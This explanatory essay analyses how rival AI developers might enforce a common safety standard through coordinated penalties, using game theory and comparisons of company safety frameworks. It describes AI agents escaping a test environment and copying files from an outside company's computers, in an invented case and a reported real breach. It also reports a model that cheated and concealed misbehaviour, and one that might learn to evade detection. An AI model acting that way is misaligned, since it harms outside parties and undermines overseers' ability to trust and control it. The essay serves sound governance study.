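# Shared safety standards and coordinated penalties among competing AI developers: who decides what counts as a breach?

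## What does it mean for rival AI developers to enforce a common safety standard?

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. These frontier developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, compete for customers, investors and staff, and each forms its own view of how much risk a new model carries. One way to limit that risk is for the companies to police each other. They would agree on a common standard, a set of rules and procedures for determining what counts as a breach. If one developer breached the standard, the others would respond with a coordinated penalty, in which several independent parties each penalize a developer for the same breach without needing a government order.

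Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch their own safety standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. But any standard needs someone to enforce it, and companies that compete with each other are unusual enforcers.

### An invented case

Suppose five developers have signed a common standard. One clause requires each to take reasonable steps to keep AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) away from outside computers during tests. Developer X then tests how well its agents can break into computer systems. The agents find a flaw in the test environment, get onto the internet and enter an outside company's computers, where they copy some files. X stops the test the same day and informs the company. X's four rivals, A, B, C and D, must decide whether to penalise it.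 This case is invented, but *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes a similar real one, in which OpenAI models under test breached the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

Nobody in the example denies that the agents entered the computers, but the rivals can still disagree about whether X's steps were reasonable. A may think that any escape proves they were not. C may think that X did what a careful developer would have done, and that its quick report counts in its favour. Each view is a developer's internal assessment of whether the conduct was unsafe, and it may not match the common standard.

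### Five jobs, and who could do them

An enforcement system has to get five jobs done, and the case of X calls for all of them.

| Job | What it involves in the case of X | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Write the standard | Spell out, before any incident, what "reasonable steps" requires | The developers, an industry body, a state agency |
| Establish the facts | Find out which computers the agents entered and how X had tried to contain them | An outside auditor, a regulator |
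| Rule on the case | Declare in public whether X breached the standard | A panel, an arbitrator, a vote of the members |
| Impose the penalty | Make X bear a cost | A, B, C and D, or a government |
| Hear appeals | Look again at the ruling if X contests it | A second panel, a court |

A single body, such as a strong regulator, could handle every part of enforcement, but the tasks can also be divided. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that a developer stop work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would learn of the failure and stop work on similar models, and all of them would resume only after an investigation and new precautions. Under this scheme, an outside organisation could write the tests while the developers run them. One auditor working for several developers could notify the rest when a model fails, and an ethics board,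 an industry body or a regulator could check compliance. The paper describes four versions of the scheme, from voluntary pauses under public pressure, through an agreement among developers and a single shared auditor, to a legal duty to pause.

A pause of that kind affects everyone, whereas a penalty against X would affect only X. But the pausing scheme also faces the difficulty of deciding what counts as a breach. Alaga and Schuett considered the point at which a model "fails" one of the most important and hardest parts of their proposal, and they left it open.

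In November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released an expert panel's recommendations for a more recent division of labour in California. The state would set safety standards, state-licensed auditors would test models, and state officials could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. The legislature has yet to act on the recommendations. The panel also suggested that officials, rather than the AI companies, might choose which auditor examines which developer. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports a reason for this. A staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel soft pressure to stay on good terms with the labs. A separate auditor is therefore not necessarily independent, and it matters who hires it.

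Who should write the standard is also disputed. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* quotes Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, who objected in September 2026 to the prospect of a few powerful labs in one country agreeing on shared standards. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, under the accord six American companies signed with the White House, an independent committee of each company's board is to review compliance, so something close to the third job would be done inside the developer whose conduct is in question.

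Establishing what happened, the second job, is different from deciding whether it was a breach, the third. Even if an auditor reconstructed every step the agents took, the four rivals might still disagree about what "reasonable" means. They would need a ruling, a public decision that this particular act is or is not a breach. The body that rules need not have any power to punish, because its decisions have consequences if A, B, C and D act on them.

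### Why a penalty is hard to organise

Suppose X saved $12 million by spending less on containment. Each rival can cost X $5 million by suspending a joint project with it, at a cost to that rival of $2 million. If one or two rivals act, X loses $5 million or $10 million and still gains overall. If three act, X loses $15 million and would have done better to comply. An effective penalty, one that enough parties join to deter a breach, therefore needs at least three of the four rivals.

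That creates a coordination problem in which each party acts only if it expects the others to act. If A expects just one other rival to join, A would spend $2 million and X would still profit from the breach. B, C and D can reason the same way, so all four may want X penalized and still do nothing.

To act together on a breach, rival developers need common knowledge of it, which means that everyone knows about the breach, knows that the others know, knows that the others know they know, and so on. Private agreement is not enough. Suppose rivals A, B, C and D each read the auditor's findings alone and conclude that developer X breached the standard. A doesn't know what B concluded. Even if B tells A in confidence, neither knows what C and D concluded, or what C and D believe about A and B. A ruling posted where all four are certain to read it, and where each can see that the others will read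 it, comes close to creating common knowledge. Sending each rival the same ruling in a confidential letter would not, because none of them would know that the others had received it.

Even when all four have read the ruling, each has an incentive not to punish, because punishing costs money. If A is sure that B, C and D will act, it can save its $2 million by staying out, since three are enough. Each of the others can make the same calculation. Considered as a single event, the penalty also brings no return, because the breach has already happened and suspending the project does not get the outside company's files back or refund anything to A.

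Any return on A's $2 million comes from repeated interaction, in the form of continued protection against later breaches. The same five companies will face each other again next year and the year after, so each can base its conduct on what the others did before. If A stays out now, B, C and D may decline to act when a later breach harms A, and X may conclude that penalties are an empty threat.

How much that protection is worth depends on discounting, the practice of counting a future benefit for less than the same benefit today. With a discount factor of 0.9, a dollar next year counts as 90 cents now, a dollar in two years as 81 cents, and so on. Let working penalties spare A half a million dollars of harm every year, starting next year. If δ stands for the discount factor, the whole stream is worth

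0.5 × δ / (1 − δ) million dollars today.

At δ = 0.9 this comes to $4.5 million, more than the $2 million cost of joining. At δ = 0.7 it comes to about $1.2 million, so A does better to stay out. A breaks even at δ = 0.8. This assumes that A would lose its protection by staying out. If the others would keep protecting A anyway, even a very patient A has no reason to pay.

The discount factor must also include the chance that the relationship ends. Suppose A's discount factor would otherwise be 0.9, but A believes there is a 20 percent chance each year that one developer will pull so far ahead that its rivals' penalties no longer matter. A's effective discount factor is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is below the balance point. A developer that expects the race to end soon has less reason to make sacrifices now for order in the years afterward, and some people in the industry do expect something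 like this.

### Why one developer rarely holds back alone

Competition also tempts X to skimp on containment. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competing labs that each count only their own share of the hazard fast development creates for all, but keep the full gain from moving faster and improve their odds of winning a commercial prize. With three labs, removing the contest for the prize closes over 90 percent of the gap between this racing pace and a coordinated one if it is done first, but only the remaining 39 percent if each lab already counts the whole hazard. The figures differ so much because the contest and the neglect of shared hazard overlap as pressures to race. Labs in the model cannot change their research shares over time, so the percentages are a poor guide to any actual company, but the mechanism does not depend on the exact figures.

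*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants in a stylised race chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. The participants were not companies with boards and lawyers, but the result suggests that a developer's willingness to follow a standard may depend on its place in the race. A penalty that pushes a developer further behind could therefore make its next decision less safe.

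*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes a more hopeful pattern, the "pacing profile". The leading firm races until its capabilities exceed what safety research can handle by a chosen margin, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. The trailing firm always races. If the firms are level, both pause, unless capabilities are already too far above the safety threshold, in which case both race.

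On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement warning that AI development could soon accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the work of AI research. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back.

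More than 1,200 people eventually signed the open letter, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Many signatories were senior, but together they made up a small part of the workforce. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a count based on LinkedIn staff numbers that puts them at 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of those at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the idea as companies. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

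### What the signatories disagreed about

The statement was a request for tools, and people could sign it without wanting anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* highlights how much the signatories' views differed. akrolsmir (2026) gives a fuller picture in *Pacing the Frontier*, copying all 70 comments that were public on the first day.

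The signatories disagreed about the danger. David Clyde of OpenAI feared every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet, but he wanted the option to slow down. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that pacing could do more harm than good without proper care, and signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one.

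They also differed about who should be in charge. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government stepped in. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic considered the risks too serious for voluntary commitments and called for binding regulation. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not be excessive. Lauren Deason of Meta supported international cooperation but thought it needed a much clearer definition of "pacing".

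These are personal remarks from people who chose to comment, so they cannot establish any company's position. But they show that people who share a general worry, and in some cases an employer, can disagree about whether present conduct is dangerous. Schulman valued the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" of a possible need for coordination, and Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once everyone sees that the others also want to slow down. That may be right about the general wish to slow down, but A, B, C and D would still have to decide whether X's containment was reasonable.

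Do the four rivals then need a final authority whose ruling settles the question for everyone in the system, or could each interpret a published standard for itself? With or without such an authority, what happens to enforcement when their own judgements differ? In the example, if C and D conclude that X did nothing wrong and don't penalize it, A and B can take only $10 million from X between them, and X keeps $2 million of what it saved.

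## Why do penalties without a central enforcer depend on a shared classification?

The four rivals in the case of developer X have no state behind them, and they compete too closely for anyone to rely on their sense of fairness. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), the economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast surveyed the research and found that scholars usually explain obedience to rules either by a government's power to punish or by people's natural taste for fairness or for obeying the law. They wanted an explanation for self-interested parties with no government over them, and concluded that such parties can deter wrongdoing by withdrawing their cooperation, provided that each has a reason to do so despite what it loses, and that all of them penalize the same acts.

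The mathematics behind that conclusion comes from Hadfield and Weingast's *What is Law?* (2011), which models two customers who buy from one seller. The model gives exact answers to two questions that the rival developers also face: when a joint penalty deters, and how closely a common standard has to match a party's own judgement before that party will accept a loss to enforce it.

### Two buyers and a seller

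Buyers A and B (customers, not the developers A and B) each buy a good from the same seller in every period, and there is no last period. Each pays a price P in advance for a good worth V, and the seller spends c to deliver it properly. In every period, the seller has a chance w, for each buyer, of getting an opportunity to deliver something that buyer would consider wrongful. A seller who takes the opportunity saves c and keeps P, and the buyer gets nothing of value. Everyone can see what the seller delivered.

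Nobody else can see how a buyer will judge a delivery. Suppose ten days is a normal delivery time, and a buyer, B, has just reorganised its factory so that it keeps no stock. A delivery on day nine would satisfy most customers but leave B's machines idle. Hadfield and Weingast call a buyer's private way of sorting deliveries its "idiosyncratic logic". B cannot simply disclose this logic, because it reaches its verdict by weighing many circumstances together, and outsiders cannot reproduce that reasoning with reasonable effort. The verdict can also change over time, as it did when B reorganised its factory.

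A joint boycott works poorly when it depends on each buyer's private judgement. If both buyers stopped buying whenever either felt cheated, each would have to take the other's word for it. The seller could not predict which deliveries would set off a boycott, and so could not avoid one by behaving better.

The buyers therefore need a classification that all three parties can consult. In the model, an outside institution supplies one through its reasoning, called R. R classifies every possible delivery, whether to A or to B, as wrongful or not wrongful, but the institution cannot punish anyone. Hadfield and Weingast include village elders, rabbinical teachings, English common law and the Archbishop of Hamburg among their examples. They treat procedures, including the rules on evidence and on who may argue a case, as part of R because procedures affect verdicts. For AI developers, R is a common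 standard together with the body that rules on it.

A familiar way to sustain costly punishment in game theory is to punish anyone who doesn't take part, then anyone who fails to punish those people, and so on. Hadfield and Weingast exclude such strategies from their model, partly because these threats require an agreed definition of cheating, which the buyers in their model lack. They wanted to show instead that a buyer could itself benefit from punishing.

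### When a boycott deters the seller

A seller who cheats one buyer once saves c. If only that buyer stops buying for the next period, the seller loses the profit on one sale, P − c. Because the loss comes a period later, the seller values it at only δ(P − c), where δ is again the discount factor. Cheating is therefore profitable if c > δ(P − c), or equivalently c > δP/(1 + δ).

If both buyers stop buying for a period, the seller loses twice as much, and cheating no longer pays if c < 2δP/(1 + 2δ). Put together, these give Condition 1, under which one boycotter is too few and two are enough:

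δP/(1 + δ) < c < 2δP/(1 + 2δ)

The rest of the model uses an example with invented numbers. The good is worth $15 to each buyer and sells for $10, proper delivery costs the seller $5, and w is 0.2, so the seller has an opportunity to cheat a given buyer in one period out of five. Cheating saves the seller $5. At δ = 0.9, a lone boycott costs the seller $4.50 in present value and a joint boycott costs $9, so only a joint boycott deters cheating. Condition 1 holds for any delivery cost c between about $4.74 and $6.43.

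Hadfield and Weingast also assume that buyers would rather keep buying from an unreliable seller than not buy at all. In the example, a buyer without protection expects 0.8 × $15 − $10 = $2 from each purchase. A buyer gives up this $2 when it boycotts for one period, just as each rival would lose $2 million by suspending its joint project with X.

### Who starts a boycott and who joins it

Suppose the seller cheats one of the buyers in period 0. In period 1, A boycotts alone and announces that it is acting under R. In period 2, A boycotts again, and B decides whether to join. If B joins, from period 3 onwards the seller expects a joint boycott after any delivery that counts as cheating under R, and stops making such deliveries.

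How much this helps a buyer depends on convergence, r, the share of deliveries the buyer judges wrongful that R also prohibits. If r = 1, R prohibits all of them. If r = 0.5, R permits half of them, so those deliveries continue.

B compares one lost purchase with a long run of better ones. Joining costs it $2 now. In every later period it avoids a share r of the wrongful deliveries, which is worth r × w × V, or $3 × r. At δ = 0.9 the whole stream is worth nine times one period's gain, or $27 × r, so B joins if r is at least 2/27, or about 0.07. The general version is Condition 3:

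r for B ≥ ((1 − δ)/δ) × ((1 − w)/w − P/(wV))

A has a harder decision to make. It boycotts for two periods, at a cost of $2 plus a discounted $1.80, and its protection cannot begin until period 3. It also has to guess whether B will follow. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B joins. At δ = 0.9 and p = 0.5, the expected protection is worth 0.5 × 8.1 × $3 × r, or $12.15 × r, against a cost of $3.80. A starts the boycott only if r is at least 0.31 or so. This is Condition 2:

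r for A ≥ (1/p) × ((1 − δ²)/δ²) × ((1 − w)/w − P/(wV))

The table shows the lowest convergence at which each buyer will act, for four levels of patience. Values above 1 cannot be reached, because a standard can match a buyer's judgement at most 100% of the time.

| Discount factor δ | B joins if r is at least | A starts, sure that B will join (p = 1), if r is at least | A starts, with even odds that B will join (p = 0.5), if r is at least |
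|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 1.39 (impossible) |
| 0.6 | 0.44 | 1.19 (impossible) | 2.37 (impossible) |

In the bottom row, A would not start a boycott even if R matched its judgement perfectly and B were certain to follow, because the two boycotts would cost A $3.20 and the protection would be worth only $2.70. The order fails only because nobody goes first. B would have joined under any standard that caught 44 per cent of the wrongs it cared about, and a joint boycott would still have deterred the seller, since Condition 1 also holds at δ = 0.6.

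The thresholds change with the prices, but A's is always higher than B's. Hadfield and Weingast attribute this to A's longer boycott and its uncertainty about whether B will find R acceptable. They add that although A moves first, it cannot pull the standard too far towards its own judgement, because B would then refuse to join. A has more room when B is more patient. At δ = 0.9, B would accept a standard that ignored more than nine in ten of its own complaints, but at δ = 0.6 it would accept only one that ignored far fewer.

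Under these formulas, a boycott becomes harder to organise when the seller has fewer opportunities to cheat. If w is 0.1 instead of 0.2, an unprotected buyer expects $3.50 from each purchase, so a boycott costs more, while perfect protection is worth only $1.50 per period. At δ = 0.9, B's threshold rises to 0.26, and if A thinks B is as likely as not to join, A will not start a boycott under any standard. Buyers who rarely suffer have little reason to pay for enforcement. They would have more reason if a breach did far more damage than the loss of one delivery, which matters for AI because the worst breaches may be both rare and very harmful.

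### Developers who expect the race to end soon

For rival AI developers, the table suggests that a common standard is most at risk before anyone has enforced it. The developer with a discount factor of 0.72 a year thought that one company might soon pull decisively ahead. On the example's figures, it would join a penalty that another developer had started even if the standard matched its own judgement only about a quarter of the time. To start a penalty itself, it would need to be at least 62 per cent sure of support, even if it agreed with the standard completely. Two such developers could each wait for the other to start.

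Heavy discounting also makes an offender harder to deter, because it cares less about later penalties. In the example, a joint boycott no longer deters the offender once δ falls to 0.5. Between 0.5 and about 0.63, a boycott would deter the offender, but no buyer would be willing to start one.

The length of a period also matters, because δ measures impatience from one round of dealings to the next. A factor of 0.72 a year is about 0.92 a quarter. If the developers dealt with one another every quarter, on otherwise the same terms, A's threshold at even odds would fall to roughly 0.24. Prompt penalties and standards that show results within months would therefore suit impatient rivals better than an annual review.

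The buyers in the model cannot agree on a boycott together, but developers can talk, within the limits of competition law. An agreement to act at the same time would spare any one of them the loss that A takes in the first period. Once a joint penalty has succeeded, joining another is also easier to justify, because a later boycott lasts one period and the threshold for taking part is close to B's. The difficulty shown in these numbers is therefore mainly in the first case, when no developer has yet seen another take a loss to enforce the standard.

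### Why B punishes a wrong done to A

The model's main result is Proposition 1. If Conditions 1, 2 and 3 all hold, there is an equilibrium in which the seller avoids every delivery that R condemns for as long as R continues to suit both buyers, and everyone expects both buyers to boycott if it ever makes one. An equilibrium here is a set of strategies and beliefs that no party can gain by abandoning. The strategies run as follows:

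- A boycotts in periods 1 and 2 and names R as its reason.
- B joins in period 2 if A boycotted in period 1.
- After a successful joint boycott, each buyer boycotts for one period whenever R condemns a delivery to either of them, as long as R still matches its own judgement closely enough.
- The seller takes every opportunity to cheat until it sees a joint boycott, and then avoids whatever R condemns.

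Under these strategies, B gives up a purchase when the seller cheats A, even though B has lost nothing and doesn't care what happens to A. B does this to influence what A and the seller will believe afterwards. Because a buyer's judgement can shift, nobody is certain that R still suits B. If B boycotts, A and the seller conclude that it does. If B keeps buying, they conclude that R no longer suits B and that there will never be another joint boycott. A then has no reason to boycott in future, and the seller goes back to cheating both buyers.

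In the example, if R catches half of the deliveries that B objects to, B expects $3.50 from each purchase instead of $2 once the seller is deterred. If B doesn't join the boycott, it collects $2 now and $2 in every later period, worth $20 at δ = 0.9. If it joins, it gets nothing now and $3.50 in every later period, worth $31.50. Hadfield and Weingast also allow for a small chance, ε, that R no longer suits the other buyer, in which case B's sacrifice achieves nothing. Even if ε is 0.1, joining is worth about $30.

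B's reason for joining A's boycott depends on a shared classification. If A boycotted whenever it disliked a delivery, B could not predict which deliveries those would be, and A and the seller could not infer from B's participation what either buyer would punish next. B would give up trade only to show general displeasure. Because A named R, they can infer from B's boycott that B will help punish any delivery R condemns, including deliveries to B.

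This distinguishes the model from the usual account of law as coordination. Drivers choosing a side of the road would all rather agree than not, so a public announcement is enough. Hadfield and Weingast stress that coordination is necessary in their model but not sufficient. If R is too far from B's own judgement, B would rather be cheated occasionally than bear the burden of enforcing R, however clear R is. A common standard for AI developers could be clear and still fail for the same reason.

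Even in its own setting, the result shows only that an order of this kind can last once it exists. The two buyers could equally well never boycott, since a buyer who boycotts alone only loses money. Hadfield and Weingast leave open how institutions such as R come about and how buyers choose among them. The result also relies on beliefs under which one missed boycott destroys everyone's confidence for good, which leaves little room for honest disagreement about what R requires.

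### What the standard has to be like

Both buyers will keep punishing under R only if each does better under R than with no boycotts. Hadfield and Weingast use this condition to explain features of law that philosophers usually defend as fair or as limits on government power.

Generality follows most directly, because B would gain nothing by enforcing R if it protected only A. R therefore has to cover the situations that both buyers care about. It is also more likely to succeed if it uses abstract terms, because the people who write it do not know B's circumstances. A general principle might cover B's next problem, which a list of decided cases would probably miss. The buyers need not value equal treatment for any of this to hold. Hadfield and Weingast show how narrow such generality can be by adding a third buyer, C, whose help is not needed for deterrence. If A and B belong to the elite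 and C is a peasant, R need not count mistreatment of C as a wrong, and the boycotts will work as well as before.

A standard among AI developers could leave people out in the same way. If three of X's four rivals are enough for an effective penalty, the standard needs the consent of only three of them. It could go ahead without the fourth, which might be a smaller company with different models and risks. It could also go ahead without the consent of members of the public who have no penalty to impose.

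Openness means that a party can bring its own information and arguments into a case. R cannot contain an answer for every circumstance in advance, because many relevant facts are known to only one buyer and some events have not happened yet. If B can explain to the institution why a delivery on day nine stopped its factory, it can expect R to match its own judgement more often. Hadfield and Weingast offer this as a conjecture, which Proposition 1 does not prove. Among developers, the offender would need the same access as its accusers. Developer X would want to show how it had contained its agents, and C would want that evidence heard before it gave up $2 million.

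Buyers need the rules to stay stable for much longer than sellers do. A seller who wants to avoid punishment needs them to hold only from its decision until the judgement on it. Buyers who boycott give up trade now for protection over many later periods, so a boycott gains them very little if the rules might change completely next year. In AI, techniques and risks change quickly, and developers might want to rewrite their standard with every new generation of models. Each version could be clear enough to follow but not last long enough to be worth enforcing. A standard with lasting general principles and replaceable technical details might do better, although the buyer-seller model does not show where to draw the line between them.

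Proposition 1 assumes that R is public, free to consult and unambiguous. Hadfield and Weingast infer that R needs a single arbiter for unclear cases, which is more than they prove.

### From buyers to AI developers

Hadfield and Weingast did not write the model with AI companies in mind, so applying it to them is an extension. They did intend it to travel. In a note, Hadfield and Weingast say that it can describe any potential wrongdoer facing a community of potential victims who can impose some penalty, and they suggest a landlord and his serfs. The roles could carry over to the case of developer X like this:

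| In the model | Among AI developers |
|---|---|
| The seller | Developer X, deciding how much to spend on containment |
| The seller's saving, c | The $12 million that X saves |
| Buyers A and B | X's four rivals |
| A buyer's idiosyncratic logic | A rival's own judgement of whether conduct is unsafe |
| R | The common standard and the body that issues rulings on it |
| A one-period boycott by both buyers | Suspension of joint projects by at least three rivals |

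The core of the argument still applies to AI developers. X can avoid only the penalties it can foresee, and it cannot foresee the results of four companies' private safety assessments, even if all four are sincere.

The model also fits developers badly because each buyer in it judges only its own deliveries. B has no opinion about whether the seller cheated A, so it can readily accept R's answer. Developers do form opinions about each other's conduct. C thinks that X took reasonable care, so complying with a ruling against X would mean spending $2 million to punish something C considers right. Under the model's logic, C still has a reason to comply if it expects the standard to serve it well over many future cases. But C would be acting against its own view of the case, which the buyers never have to do.

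A boycotting buyer also protects itself from being cheated next, whereas none of the four rivals lost anything directly when X's agents entered an outside company's computers. Penalizing X would benefit the rivals more diffusely, by reducing the risk of a serious accident, public anger at the whole industry, or hurried regulation. Developers that never joined a penalty would share each of these benefits. The outside company has the strongest complaint but may have no project with X to suspend. It is in the same position as C the peasant, and the standard protects it only if the developers have their own reasons to want that.

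The model also leaves out free riding, as Hadfield and Weingast acknowledge. Both buyers must act in the model, so neither can leave the penalty to the other, whereas one of X's four rivals could leave it to the other three. Hadfield and Weingast still expect a free rider to lose something, because its failure to join the penalty makes the others doubt that the standard still has support. They think this effect would be stronger in groups small enough for each member's conduct to be noticed. Five developers are a small group, but the model does not show whether the doubt would cost a free rider more than the $2 million it saved.

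The buyers also see every delivery at no cost. But a developer runs its tests in private, and its rivals may learn about an escape late, or only in the form the developer chooses. Hadfield's recent writing on AI addresses this problem more than penalties between companies. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that law has to supply ways to produce and apply rules as well as the rules themselves, which is close to the idea that R is an institution and not just a list. She proposes registers of frontier models, registration and identification for autonomous agents, and "regulatory markets" in which private companies develop and deliver regulatory services. A workshop she hosted with the Center for AI Safety in August 2026 informed related proposals in AI Frontiers, including identifiers that would trace harm by an agent to a responsible party and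 "model deployment cards" that would report how agents behave after release.

Measures like these would help rivals see what buyers in the model can see without such help, but they would not establish whether X's containment was reasonable. Hadfield has a connection to one of the companies concerned. Her curriculum vitae (Hadfield, 2026) lists a part-time visiting research post at Google alongside her professorship of AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University.

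Perhaps the largest difference is that a buyer in the model can never be the offender, so it has nothing to fear from a strict R and wants R to condemn as much as possible of what it dislikes. A developer that might punish X could be in X's place next year, so it has to weigh the protection it gets from the standard against what the standard will cost it in compliance and penalties. In the running example, a buyer with r = 0.5 gains $1.50 a period from enforcement. If the same standard cost that buyer $1.50 or more a period as a potential offender, the buyer would have no reason to enforce it. Developers may therefore prefer a mild standard to one that matches their own view of what is safe, and a high r would not guarantee that they take part.

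Hadfield and Weingast set false accusations aside. They assume that if a buyer is content with a delivery, the other buyer never hears of it, so R cannot trigger a boycott over conduct that the recipient thought was fine. They also leave out the buyer who threatens an honest seller with a boycott to extract money. That is a reasonable simplification for customers, who gain nothing from a seller's losses. But Developer A could win customers and staff if a penalty slowed X down, which gives it a motive to see breaches where there were none. A false sanction, meaning a penalty for conduct that was not a breach, would harm the system as well as X, because the other developers would learn that careful behaviour does not protect them from penalties and would have less reason to be careful.

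## What would the standard classify, and how far do developers' judgements differ today?

A common standard for AI developers could classify what a model can do (capability), what it did (behaviour), and what the developer did or failed to do (conduct). In the case of developer X, the agents' skill at breaking into computers is a capability, their entry into the outside company's systems is behaviour, and X's containment, monitoring and response are conduct.

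### Why penalties fit conduct

A model's capabilities are a poor reason to penalise its developer. A model that finds security flaws can help defenders as well as attackers, and a developer often learns how capable a model is only by training and testing it. If rivals penalised capability, developers would have a reason to test less. Capability is better used to decide what duties a developer has, such as stronger security around a more dangerous model.

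Behaviour is closer to actual harm, but penalising a developer for everything its models do wrong would also discourage it from looking for problems. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June and noted that it cheated and concealed misbehaviour. Some of the evidence came from incidents that OpenAI had found through its own monitoring and chosen to share. METR took this openness as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. It would worry more about a later model that showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to evade detection. Penalising each reported incident would have punished OpenAI most for the monitoring and disclosure that METR wanted it to continue.

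A developer chooses its conduct, so the threat of a penalty can change it. X can foresee a penalty for ignoring an alarm far more easily than a penalty for whatever its agents might try next. But judging conduct requires evidence about capability and behaviour. An ordinary test environment may be adequate for a model that cannot find unknown software flaws, but using it for one that can may be careless. Using the same environment again would look worse if X's agents had already escaped from it once. A ruling on X would therefore need the results of earlier capability tests, a record of what the agents did, and a timeline of what X's staff knew when they made each decision.

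The main alternative is strict liability, under which X would be penalised whenever its agents entered an outside computer, however careful it had been. Enforcing this rule would take much less evidence, and X would have a reason to take precautions that outsiders would not have thought to require. But the rule would penalise a careful developer for bad luck, and a reckless one only after harm occurs, which is too late if the harm cannot be repaired.

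### How three developers classify risk

Most published safety policies start from capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with such policies and puts capability thresholds first among the elements they share. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

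| | Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | Google DeepMind (version 3.1, April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical threats; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and misalignment |
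| Main thresholds | CB-1: significant help with non-novel weapons for people with basic technical training. CB-2: a substitute for the scarce experts needed for novel weapons. Separate thresholds for the other two categories | High: could amplify existing routes to severe harm. Critical: could open unprecedented new routes | Tracked Capability Levels for significant risk; Critical Capability Levels for severe risk |
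| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, with board and trust approval in some cases | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | An internal "governance function" |
| What follows | Safeguards and published risk analysis; a duty to delay only in certain competitive situations | Safeguards before deployment at High, and during development as well at Critical | A review of the remaining risk before external deployment and some internal uses; a safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe enough) at Critical levels |

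Developers' lists of risks differ. Google DeepMind has a threshold for models that can manipulate people on a large scale. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI explained its decision to handle persuasion outside its main framework, but it covers harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal obligations. Anthropic has no threshold for manipulation and no separate one for cyberattacks. This does not mean Anthropic ignores those risks, since it has other policies and describes the policy containing these thresholds as limited to the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. But if each developer applied its own list to a rival, the same model could cross one company's threshold when another company has no such threshold.

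Even where the developers' lists overlap, their thresholds differ. Anthropic counts research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. Google DeepMind's comparable level requires AI that can do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, for roughly what the team costs. A system that could do all of this work at three times the cost of the staff would meet Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic also has a second test, a doubling in the rate of AI progress. It clarified in July 2026 that this test is not met if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes.

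The answer also depends on how certain a developer must be, and two developers could disagree over the same test results only because they place the burden of proof differently. OpenAI announced in August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model, and it treated that doubt as reason enough to act. Google DeepMind likewise defines one of its tracked levels by whether it can rule out a model significantly undermining human control. Anthropic's doubling test combines two standards of proof. The company must observe or expect the doubling, but it need only find it plausible that automation is substantially responsible.

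Some duties also depend on what rivals do. Google DeepMind may judge that a release adds little risk if similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it is clearly ahead, but the promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. These provisions make sense for a company acting alone. In a common standard, however, a developer that weakened its safeguards would also reduce its rivals' duties, and it could then cite their weaker safeguards to defend its own.

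All three companies make the final decision internally. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective, and Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

### A result that depended on the scoring rule

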